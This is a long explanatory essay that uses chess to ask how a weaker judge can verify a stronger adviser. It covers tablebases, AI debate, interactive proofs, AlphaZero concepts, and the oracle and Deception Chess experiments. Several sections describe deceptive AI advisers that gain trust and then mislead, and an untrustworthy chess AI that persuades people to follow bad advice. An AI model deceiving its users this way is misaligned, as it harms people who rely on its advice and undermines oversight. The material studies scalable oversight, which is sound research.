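To fill the table, a program first marks the positions in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position in which White, to move, can reach a marked position. Next it marks the positions in which Black is to move and every legal move leads to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new, and does the same for Black's wins. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force mate.

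The club player can check any entry using only the rules. Suppose the table lists a position as a win for White in 20 moves. He looks up the position after each of White's legal moves. At least one must be listed as a loss for Black in 19, and none as a faster loss. In a position that Black loses in 19, every Black move must lead to a White win in 19 or fewer, and at least one must lead to a win in exactly 19.

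If every entry passes these tests, the whole table is right, because the numbers fall with each move until mate. Without the numbers, two positions could each be marked as won only because the other was, and White could move back and forth between them forever.

Nobody could check billions of entries by hand, but another programmer can write a short program to do it, or rebuild the table and compare the two. The club player would still have to trust the software and the machine, but not anyone's judgement of chess. Spot checks alone could miss rare errors. If he found no error in 1,000 random entries, he could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% were wrong, but a table of 17.8 billion positions could still contain about 53 million wrong entries.

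An entry can pass all these tests and still make no sense to anybody. Stiller's *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (1996) reports a win that takes 243 moves to reach the capture that simplifies the game, and 262 to reach mate. White has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights, an ending that players had thought was drawn. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) notes that in most cases the slightest inaccuracy by White allows an immediate draw.

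For most of the 262 moves, the pieces circle the board without visible progress. A grandmaster playing through them can explain little more than a beginner could. If he wonders why White moved the king to one square and not the next, he can look up the alternative and find that it draws or takes longer. He can confirm every move this way, but he will not have a plan he could use if the knights stood somewhere else.

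People can understand some long wins. The longest five-piece win takes 115 moves, with two knights against a pawn, and according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the tables confirmed much of what the endgame analyst Troitsky had worked out by hand. But long wins tend to become harder to understand as the tables grow. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* shows an eight-piece position with a white pawn two squares from becoming a queen. White needs 273 moves just to reach a clearly winning position, even though a reader would guess that White wins by clearing a path for the pawn.

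A table's result also depends on the rules it uses. Tournament players may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so White could not win Stiller's ending against an opponent who knew this rule. Most tables also leave out castling.

Tables can also reveal errors in old games. Lichess describes a partial eight-piece table that covers an ending Viktor Korchnoi played against Ruslan Ponomariov in 2001. The table gives the position as a win for White, and Korchnoi did win, but only after several errors by both players.

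### Playing the position out

If no table covers the position, the club player can set it up after the disputed move and have others play it out to see who wins. He should not play either side himself, because if he loses to an engine with White and then with Black, he learns only that the engine is stronger.

Even a grandmaster's result can be misleading. *Reference fallible endgame play* (Haworth, 2003) re-examines two games in which the grandmaster Walter Browne had a queen against the rook of Belle, a program by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. Belle defended with a complete table of the ending, so it always held out as long as possible. In each game, Browne had fifty moves to mate or win the rook, and needed 31 with perfect play.

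By move 42 of the first game, Browne's inaccuracies had added 27 moves to the win. Even if he had played perfectly from then on, he would have needed 58 moves altogether, and Belle claimed a draw. He studied the game with the computer's help and tried again. This time he added only 19 moves to the 31 needed with perfect play, and he won on move 50, the last one allowed.

By the table's standard, which ignores the fifty-move rule, Browne's position stayed winning throughout both games. Anyone who judged the first position by the game's result would have wrongly called it a draw.

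Luck may have affected the second result too. When several defences lasted equally long, Belle apparently picked one at random. Haworth estimates that always picking the defence that a player like Browne would find hardest would have gained Belle about a quarter of a move on average, and Browne had no moves to spare.

Haworth's model also shows why long wins are so hard to play accurately. The chance of choosing a move that leaves a win in d moves is proportional to d^(−c), where a higher c means a more skilful player. He puts Browne at roughly c = 20. Such a player would pick the faster win 87% of the time when choosing between moves that leave wins in 10 and 11, but only 66% of the time when the wins are in 30 and 31. Most slips therefore come far from the end, where they are hardest to notice.

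To check the pawn push, the club player would do better to have an engine play both sides. If White keeps drawing against an equal opponent after giving up the pawn, the push probably did not lose the game. But two copies of one engine share the same weaknesses, such as the Go engine KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, so their games may not reveal a mistake caused by one of them.

### Two strong players and a weak judge

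In a game between two strong players who both want to win, each looks for the best move, so the spectator doesn't have to. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built a general method on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements, each trying only to win. A human who knows less than either system decides which one won.

In Go, if AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of about its own strength can judge it. But another copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends and even a novice can count the score.

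Suppose two masters argue about the pawn push by playing out the moves. The master who thinks it is a mistake takes the pawn, and the one defending the push answers. The club player doesn't need to check the other twenty-nine replies, because the first master would have chosen any that was better. The same goes for every later move. For a mate in 10, the club player then follows one line of ten White moves and nine replies instead of 2 × 10^13 lines.

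This works only if the masters stick to their choices. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have admitted that Bali beat Alaska.

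Their main theorem describes how much a weak judge could learn from such a debate. The judge can do only a polynomial amount of calculation, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On his own, he can answer only the questions in the class P. If one adviser shows him solutions he can check, he can also answer those in the class NP. With two opposed debaters who make a polynomial number of statements, he can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

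The proof is short because any question in PSPACE can already be written as a game:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that the judge accepts.

One debater chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, trying to get the judge to accept, and the other chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, trying to get the judge to reject. If both play perfectly, the first debater wins exactly when the statement is true.

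A judge can use the same approach to check a count that is far too long to repeat. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a million. Bob says she is wrong, so she gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves, and Bob names the half that is wrong. They keep splitting the disputed half this way, and after about twenty steps they disagree about a single number. Up to that point the judge only has to add and subtract, and he then checks whether that number is prime.

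The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge rules correctly on the last statement, and that the debaters cannot fake the facts they show him. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether lying is really harder than refuting a lie.

Two chess masters meet some of these conditions. Neither can fake the position, and the judge can recognise mate, but the masters don't play perfectly. If each makes a mistake on 1% of moves, they have only a 45% chance of playing forty moves each without one. Their line is therefore good evidence about the pawn push, but not proof.

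Perfect play can also require more computation than the honest side can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater in the original scheme may have to simulate exponentially many steps. They designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater who can use exponentially many.

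*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a related difficulty, the obfuscated argument. The debater on the wrong side gives a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the other has no short, simple way to rebut it. Similarly, a master might be sure that a commentator's twenty-step case for a sacrifice reaches the wrong conclusion but be unable to say which step fails.

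### What happens when people judge real debates

In their first test, Irving and colleagues used a simple program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not change them.

In the newest tests, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known technologies, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

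The judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a separate group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, true or false, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The debates clearly helped people correct themselves but did not make them good judges. The percentages imply 92 judges, which is too few to show that 57.6% is reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart, so comparing only the gains makes the debate look better.

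Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often. In a larger pool that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% were right overall. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. When several people's answers were combined, with more weight given to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them, and discussing the debate in groups added almost nothing.

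Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a debate can evidently make a judge do worse than it would alone.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments helps explain why results for debate have varied. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves. In one recent study, it helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

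Chess is closer to the experiments without hidden information, because everyone sees the same board. But two masters can keep moving until mate, while Carro and colleagues' debates stopped after three turns and left the judge with an impression. A club player who only hears the masters talk for ten minutes is in much the same position as those judges, so he should ask them to play the line out instead.

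A wider gap in strength makes judging harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and others that tested four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. At the same Elo gap, debate worked best, but all four did worse as the stronger system improved.

### A proof that needs only one strong player

A judge who asks random questions can sometimes do without the second debater. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by questioning a single, much more powerful prover. An honest prover can always convince the judge of a true claim, and the judge can make the probability that any prover convinces him of a false one as small as he likes.

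Theorists apply this to generalised chess, which uses boards of any size n × n. If the game must end within a number of moves that is polynomial in n, deciding whether White can force a win is in PSPACE, so Shamir's theorem covers it. Without such a limit, a game can last exponentially long, and the problem is among the hardest in EXPTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. No proof of this kind can then exist for it unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal. The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary chess, which has only one board size, but it shows that the work of checking can grow far more slowly than the number of lines.

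The main tool is a procedure called sum-check. Take f(x, y) = x + xy, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 3 over all four combinations of x and y in which each is 0 or 1. The judge could easily add these values (0, 0, 1 and 2), but with fifty variables there would be about 10^15 of them. So he asks the prover to add up most of the terms and tests the answers. They calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

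| Round | Prover sends | Judge adds its values at 0 and 1 | Judge's random challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed | x = 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 + 5y | 5 + 10 = 15, as needed | y = 7 | 40 |

In the first round, the prover adds f over both values of y but leaves x open, which gives x + 2x = 3x. In the second, it sets x = 5 and leaves y open. Finally, the judge works out f(5, 7) = 5 + 35 = 40 himself. This matches the prover's second-round expression at y = 7, so he accepts the claim.

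Now suppose the prover claims the total is 4. It cannot send 3x, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. If it sends 4x instead, the challenge x = 5 gives 20, while the true value is 15. It has to defend the 20 with another false expression, perhaps 5 + 10y. That gives 75 at y = 7, but the judge finds that f(5, 7) is 40.

A cheating prover goes undetected only if a false expression has the same value as the true one at the challenge. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the chance of this is no more than 1 in 101 in each round, or about 2% in total. If the judge runs the whole test five times with new challenges, the total chance falls to about three in a billion.

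The prover must not know the challenge in advance. If it knew that x would be 5, it could send 23 + 59x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At x = 5 the polynomial equals 318, or 15 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the test.

The judge and prover apply the same idea to a game by turning the game into arithmetic. A final position counts as 1 if White has won and 0 otherwise. Where Black moves, they multiply the values of the resulting positions, because White must win after every reply. Where White moves, they use a formula that gives 1 if at least one move wins. Shamir's proof needs further steps to keep the expressions from growing too large.

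A master who relies on judgement cannot use this method. To send 3x, the prover had to know the exact value of f in every case. Suppose an honest prover had three of the four values right but thought that f(1, 1) was 1 instead of 2. It would claim a total of 2, and the judge would almost certainly reject it, just as he would reject a liar.

Answering the challenges also takes information that chess experience cannot supply. A challenge such as "x = 5" doesn't correspond to any chess move, and the answer combines the exact values of all the continuations. A master who has looked at ten of them and thinks White is comfortable cannot work it out. The best engines could not do so either for the position on move fourteen, since they only estimate its value. Someone with the complete solution to an endgame could take part, but a player who relies on judgement is better off debating, where strong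 but imperfect moves still count as evidence.

### Learning the idea behind the move

After all these checks, the club player still would not know why the master pushed the pawn. One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps somebody find similar moves in new positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

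AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess ideas can be read from those numbers, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people did not already have.

They compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. For each comparison they looked for a simple pattern in the numbers, which they called a concept. Written as a vector v, it had to satisfy

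v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ holds the network's numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, the inequality was reversed. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they preferred those with mostly small or zero entries.

The researchers then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in positions of that kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they could not describe these concepts consistently better using AlphaZero's games than using human games.

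Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and main lines. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
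|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be more than twice the error, so it is probably real, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

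In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreated to e3. This gave Black an extra pawn move, but the move weakened the black king, which let White sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop three moves later and come out better. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

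The improvement may not have come from the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero, a grandmaster might just look for stranger moves in the next set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

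The study shows only that four exceptional players probably became better at predicting a stronger player's moves, because matching AlphaZero's move is different from finding a sound one. These four were close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from examples without explanations, but Schut and colleagues think other players might need a different kind of teaching.

The club player can test, on a smaller scale, the master's explanation that he gave up the pawn for the open file. He could collect twenty positions in which strong players could have made a similar sacrifice, and guess in ten of them whether they did. Then he could ask the master to explain when an open file is worth a pawn, and guess the other ten. If he does no better than before, either the explanation left out what mattered or he did not understand it. If he goes from five right to nine, he has probably learned something,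 although with so few positions luck could easily account for part of the gain.

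## What if the stronger player wants you to be wrong?

Testing the master's explanation on twenty positions makes sense only if the master is trying to teach the club player. During the game, the master wants the club player to be wrong. If he said that the pawn was poisoned, the club player would learn nothing, because the master would want him to believe it whether or not it was true.

The weaker player can learn more from a draw offer, because the stronger player can't withdraw it before getting an answer. If a master who expects to score 0.97 against a weaker player offers a draw, which is worth 0.5, he probably thinks something has gone wrong with his position.

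Once a master has let go of a pawn, he cannot take the move back, and if it is a mistake, he may lose the game. A strange move by a strong player therefore deserves more respect than a strange remark. But the move is risky only if the opponent might punish it. If the master is sure that nobody will look for a refutation, he risks nothing by playing it, and the move is no better as evidence than a remark.

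### When a bluff pays

A bluff in chess is a move that a player believes is unsound but plays because he expects his opponent not to refute it. Suppose a quiet move gives the master an expected score of 0.6, while a bluff scores 0 if the opponent refutes it and 1 if he doesn't. If the chance of a refutation is p, the bluff's expected score is 1 − p, which is higher than 0.6 whenever p is below 0.4.

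To refute a bluff, the opponent has to look for the refutation and find it. The bluff is still worth 0.7 points on average if he always looks but succeeds only 30% of the time, and a full point if he never looks, however bad the sacrifice is.

The master at the weekend tournament has less reason to bluff, because his quiet moves are already worth about 0.97 points against an 1800 player. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the club player has a one-in-five chance of finding a refutation in ten minutes, and that finding it would bring him to an even game. A bluff is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 points, less than a quiet move. So the master shouldn't bluff if he knows the club player will spend those ten minutes looking, but he gains about 0.03 points by bluffing if he knows the club player will trust him.

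A master who already stands badly has much more to gain from bluffing. If quiet moves give him an expected score of only 0.2, a bluff that loses when refuted is still the better choice as long as the chance of refutation is below 80%. The same applies to a player who needs a win in the last round.

The master's record justified the club player's trust, but that trust can lead the master to play differently. With a mistake rate of 2%, about 9% of his suspicious-looking moves were mistakes. Now suppose he notices that the club player never checks, and starts playing 20 bluffs in every thousand moves. All 20 look wrong, and the other 980 moves still include about 10 suspicious-looking mistakes and 96 suspicious-looking sound moves. Counting bluffs as mistakes, about 30 of the 126 suspicious-looking moves are now mistakes, or 24%.

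Accepting every sacrifice also loses games, since some sacrifices are sound. Suppose the club player has an expected score of 0.2 after declining a sacrifice, wins after accepting a bluff, and loses after accepting a sound sacrifice. Accepting is then the better choice if more than one sacrifice in five is a bluff. The master expects 0.8 when the club player declines a bluff, compared with 0.6 from a quiet move. He stops gaining from bluffs once the club player accepts at least a quarter of his sacrifices.

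The club player needs to accept more often if he is bad at finding refutations. If he finds them only half the time after accepting, and loses otherwise, he has to accept two sacrifices in three to stop the master from gaining by bluffing. If he finds only a quarter of them, the master gains by bluffing however often the club player accepts, because even an accepted bluff scores the master 0.75 on average.

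Mikhail Botvinnik accepted what may have been a bluff and still lost, in the sixth game of the 1960 match that cost him his world title to Mikhail Tal. Tal was famous for sacrifices that nobody could calculate to the end. On move 21 he gave up a knight for little visible return, and Botvinnik took it. On move 25 Botvinnik captured Tal's queen and ended up in a lost ending, although later analysis found that he could have won by taking a pawn with his bishop instead. Analysts also found a better move for Tal shortly before that, so they refuted his follow-up more clearly than the sacrifice itself. Tal may have believed the sacrifice was sound, in which case he wasn't bluffing.

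### The friendly or hostile oracle

A player knows that his opponent wants him to lose, but he may not know what an adviser wants. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player gets advice from an oracle, a much stronger program that can only send him messages. Chance decides whether the advice is meant to help him win or to make him lose, and he knows the odds but not the outcome. A hostile oracle is likely enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it.

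Some researchers have suggested that the first very powerful AI systems should only be allowed to answer questions, so that people could benefit from them without trusting them completely. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how someone should handle such answers, and they proposed chess as a rehearsal because chess programs were already far stronger than any person.

One proposal is to train four programs together or in parallel: the player being advised, its opponent, and the two oracles. The opponent would learn separately so that it would not start playing against the oracles. The player and the opponent would be equally strong without advice, so any benefit from the advice would show up in the results. To show when the player was really using the advice, it would choose a move before hearing the oracle, and could afterwards only keep that move or switch to one the oracle had named.

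Miller and colleagues hoped to find how probable it must be that the oracle is friendly before its advice is worth hearing. It would be worse news if players ignored the oracle whenever that probability was below 40% than if they ignored it only below 20%. The researchers also wanted to vary the length of the messages, let the player ask questions, and see whether he did best by following only advice he could understand.

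Blind trust is sometimes right even when the adviser is probably hostile. In one example, a prize is behind one of N doors and only the adviser knows which. The player should listen if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 1/N. With four doors and a 30% chance of a friendly adviser, the player wins 30% of the time by listening and 25% by guessing.

In chess, bad advice usually hurts a player more than good advice helps. Suppose a player's own move is worth 0.5, a friendly oracle's move 0.55 and a hostile one's 0.1. He should follow the oracle blindly only if it is at least 89% likely to be friendly. In a nearly lost position, where his own move is worth 0.05, good advice 0.15 and bad advice nothing, a one-in-three chance that the oracle is friendly is enough. Miller and colleagues wanted to exclude such desperate cases because they show nothing about how to judge advice.

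Both oracles have a difficult job. The hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good to this particular player but turn out badly several moves later. If the player sees the problem in time, he will stop listening. If the oracle recommends strong moves first to gain his trust, he may reach a position he can win without its help. The friendly oracle has to avoid strong moves that look absurd, and it cannot prove its good intentions by anything it says, because the hostile oracle could say the same.

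### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, tried something similar with people. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first game, in which a weak player faced a computer while three stronger players advised him in a group chat. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose. He knew he was being deceived but not by whom. A second game followed with different people.

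| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 on the US scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, officially 1600 but perhaps 1200–1300 on the US scale | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

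By the rating formula, a player rated 850 should score about 0.09 against one rated 1250, while an adviser rated 1550 should score about 0.85 against the same opponent. Alex's win is therefore some evidence that the advice helped him, although the ratings are rough guesses and the computer gave away pawns for nothing. Alex thought the advice helped because his advisers kept suggesting moves he recognised as good but would not have considered.

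Alex won without working out who was lying. At the end he thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was honest, but Aphyer was one of the two liars and Zane was the honest adviser.

Aphyer had decided to give mostly good advice, build trust and betray Alex later, but the computer collapsed before he could. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer privately agreed that this was best, so he tried to prevent it by warning that the queen might get trapped, a danger he thought he had made up. Alex believed him and played a quieter queen move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped on d5, so Aphyer's attempt to mislead Alex had prevented a possible losing blunder.

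Alex's 70% was a reasonable mistake. Suppose a patient liar gives bad advice on one move in ten, and an honest adviser, through weakness, on one in twenty. Any single good suggestion is then only weak evidence of honesty, because an honest adviser makes one 95% of the time and a liar 90%. But thirty good suggestions in a row would raise the chance that an adviser is honest from one in three to about 72%, and a liar can gain the same trust by waiting to give the bad advice.

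The other liar, Adam, was less patient. He suggested the pawn move that became Alex's first big mistake, and Alex noted who had recommended it. Later Adam kept proposing a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. He explained afterwards that he felt he couldn't drop it, because an honest adviser would know the others were liars and wouldn't let them talk him out of a move.

Some of the signs were misleading. Adam suspected that a bishop move he had suggested early had exposed him, although the engine rated it about as highly as the move Alex chose. On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn's support to reach a simple winning ending, but the others distrusted the move because it looked like a sacrifice. Zane later wondered whether he should have kept such moves to himself. One reader suggested that an honest adviser could instead name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious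 and offer a safer one.

Alex took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. This was a sound way to guard against dishonesty, since one of the three was always honest, but it could not protect him from a mistake the honest adviser shared. If Aphyer had said what he really thought on move 21, all three would have recommended the blunder.

In the second game, Max lost through a mistake he could have caught himself by looking one reply ahead. On move 22, one of the liars, Blake, encouraged him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group was running out of time, so Max took the rook at once, and the computer captured his queen.

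Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying, though he may have become sure only after losing his queen. He had not realised there were two liars. When Zane told him, he correctly identified the second with 90% confidence.

Zane organised only two games, which is too few to show how often a weak player can succeed with advisers like these. If such players won 10% of their games, they would still win exactly one of two 18% of the time, and the same is true if they won 90%.

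The participants also doubted how much the games meant. Zane thought the skill gap in the first game was too small and the time too short. Aphyer said he had played his part too badly for the result to show much about a superhuman deceiver. In the second game, Max misunderstood the chess notation at least once and made moves he had not intended, which could have lost the game even with three honest advisers. Some readers thought this spoiled the experiment. Others answered that any beginner who depends on experts faces confusion and time pressure, and that good advisers should have dealt with them.

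FIDE Master Chris Land added that almost any human advice can look deceptive if the opponent is good enough to expose its weaknesses. He also described a way to mislead someone without saying anything false. When he offers his students three moves in a position, they compare them carefully and often miss a fourth that gives mate in one. A liar could likewise recommend a weak move as better than two even weaker ones.

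### Questioning both advisers

In November 2023 Richard Willis shortened the task by replacing whole games with single positions. In *AI debate*, he wrote the parts of two chess AIs that recommended different moves, one honestly and one deceptively, and invited LessWrong readers to choose between them. He intended the exercise for players rated below about 1500 on the FIDE scale.

In the first position, readers could only read the debate. A player rated 2100 on the US scale chose the liar's move, and so did one rated 1900 on Chess.com. Willis admitted this was a poor test because both moves were good and the honest one was only somewhat better.

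A third reader, rated around 1450 when in practice, spent more than twenty minutes on the debate. He leaned towards the honest adviser at first, but switched because its main line was too long for him to follow and left out a reply he thought was strong. The missing reply was in fact good, but the line was long because the adviser was answering a complicated objection in full.

In the second position, the reader could question both advisers. Adviser C recommended a quiet move to protect a pawn, which an engine rated as two pawns in White's favour. Adviser D recommended an aggressive pawn push, which the engine rated as two pawns in Black's favour. The reader asked D about several replies and got confident answers. To see how both advisers would react, he also told them that he trusted neither and was deciding between two moves of his own.

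He ended up 75% confident in D, the liar, and played the blunder. Either of the two moves he had pretended to consider would have kept the game level.

The reader had asked mainly about one defence for Black, but the push failed to a different one, a simple pawn capture. D had mentioned the capture in its opening statement and dismissed it with a line that seemed to win material for White. The reader accepted that line and never asked C about it. Even afterwards, with an engine, he could look six moves ahead without seeing why Black was winning.

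The advisers answered only the questions they were asked and could not reply to each other. Willis thought that asking C about D's main claims would have revealed the disagreement, though the reader might still have believed the wrong side. In the debates described earlier, the opposing expert finds the flaw and the judge only has to rule on it, whereas here the judge had to guess where the flaw was before either expert would discuss it.

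### Experiments with chess partners

In a controlled experiment described in the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Banovic, Yang and colleagues showed that a confident but untrustworthy chess AI could trick people into following its advice, even when they also received advice from a trustworthy one (*Being Trustworthy is Not Enough*, 2023). A second opinion is therefore not enough if the person follows whichever adviser sounds more confident.

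Another experiment used a partner of undisclosed strength that was not deceptive. In hand-and-brain chess, one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes a version in which a person could choose either role on every turn and an AI took the other.

Eight members of a local chess club took part, with online ratings from 400 to 2200. They all had the same partner, an engine called Maia set to a rating of 1500, but nobody told them its rating. They first played five turns from each of four equal positions to get used to it. Each then played a full game against a computer opponent rated close to their own level.

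*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) used Maia as the AI partner because it makes humanlike errors. Participants might have trusted a top engine blindly, but with Maia they had to consider the position and how their partner had been playing.

By the rating formula, Maia would score about 0.998 against a player rated 400 and 0.02 against one rated 2200, so the weakest participants should have handed over most decisions and the strongest very few. But both novices and advanced players reported little trust in Maia. Participants who won their game trusted it more than those who did not win.

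The participants may have judged their partner by how much it helped them, rather than by luck. A weak participant paired with a 1500-rated engine against a weak opponent should usually win, and would be right to trust the engine afterwards. The same engine might hold back a strong participant, who would be right to complain. With eight people, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Some players took an unexpected move as a sign that the AI had seen more than they had. Others were annoyed that it had spoiled their plans or moved pieces back and forth without purpose. A 400-rated player who credits a 1500-rated partner with deep insight would often be right, but a 2200-rated player who does so is making the error that Kasparov's team reportedly made about Deep Blue's rook move.

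A capable and well-meaning adviser can still do harm. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compared two kinds of occasional chess advice. One recommended the best move assuming perfect play afterwards, and the other accounted for how the person was likely to continue. The second worked better in simulations and with people, especially for weak and average players, who often could not handle the positions that the best move led to.

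The advantage shrank as advice became more frequent, because a player who gets help again on the next few moves doesn't have to play them alone. Participants had to follow every recommendation, so the study measured how useful the advice was, not whether people would have trusted it.

These results make it harder to identify a deceptive adviser from his record. Alex remembered who had recommended moves that turned out badly. But if an honest adviser recommends a sound sacrifice and the player mishandles the follow-up, he will look just like a deceptive one. An honest adviser who wants to be believed may do better to recommend simpler moves, for the same reason that a pupil may do better to play them.

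### Do explanations help or only persuade?

Explanations can help people learn when the advice is good. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020), 68 people who knew the rules but were not experts played short chess games on three consecutive days. Some received about 18 move suggestions a day, and others received the same kind of suggestions with a reason for each. The reasons led to a statistically significant improvement in play. But the suggestions were meant to help, so participants didn't have to work out which ones to reject.

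To test that directly, researchers could give players sound and unsound advice, with and without reasons, and count how often they followed each kind. They would also have to balance the difficulty of the positions across these conditions. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) used a suitable design to study a different question. Each person tried ten puzzles without guidance, ten with a strategy written by a human and ten with one written by a language model. The sets of puzzles rotated between these conditions from one group of people to the next.

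Studies outside chess have come closer to such a test, and most of their results are discouraging. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. The students then saw a language model's advice and could revise their answers. They did not give correct advice significantly more weight than wrong advice, and adding a written justification did not significantly change how much weight they gave the advice.

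In *When AI Persuades* (2026), more than 200 people made decisions with an AI's help. Some of its answers were wrong but came with explanations designed to sound credible. Most participants based their decisions on the explanations, and their trust stayed high even when the answers were wrong.

Knowing the subject does not reliably protect people from being misled. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, found that people with more expertise trusted an AI adviser less. They concluded that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people who know little. A master can check a reason against what he already knows, while a beginner may notice only that a reason was given. But in a study of deceptive explanations about news headlines, MIT Media Lab researchers found that people confident in their own knowledge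 were sometimes more easily misled.

The same researchers found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs less when the reason given had nothing to do with the headline. People could notice that a reason was irrelevant without knowing whether the headline was true, much as Max could have noticed that his queen was under attack without understanding the rest of the position.

The more successful liars in the chess experiments gave relevant reasons. Aphyer's warning about the trapped queen concerned the move under discussion, and adviser D's line was legal and did win material. The reader could have rejected D's line only by judging the position at the end of it, and he was asking for advice because he couldn't make that judgment himself.
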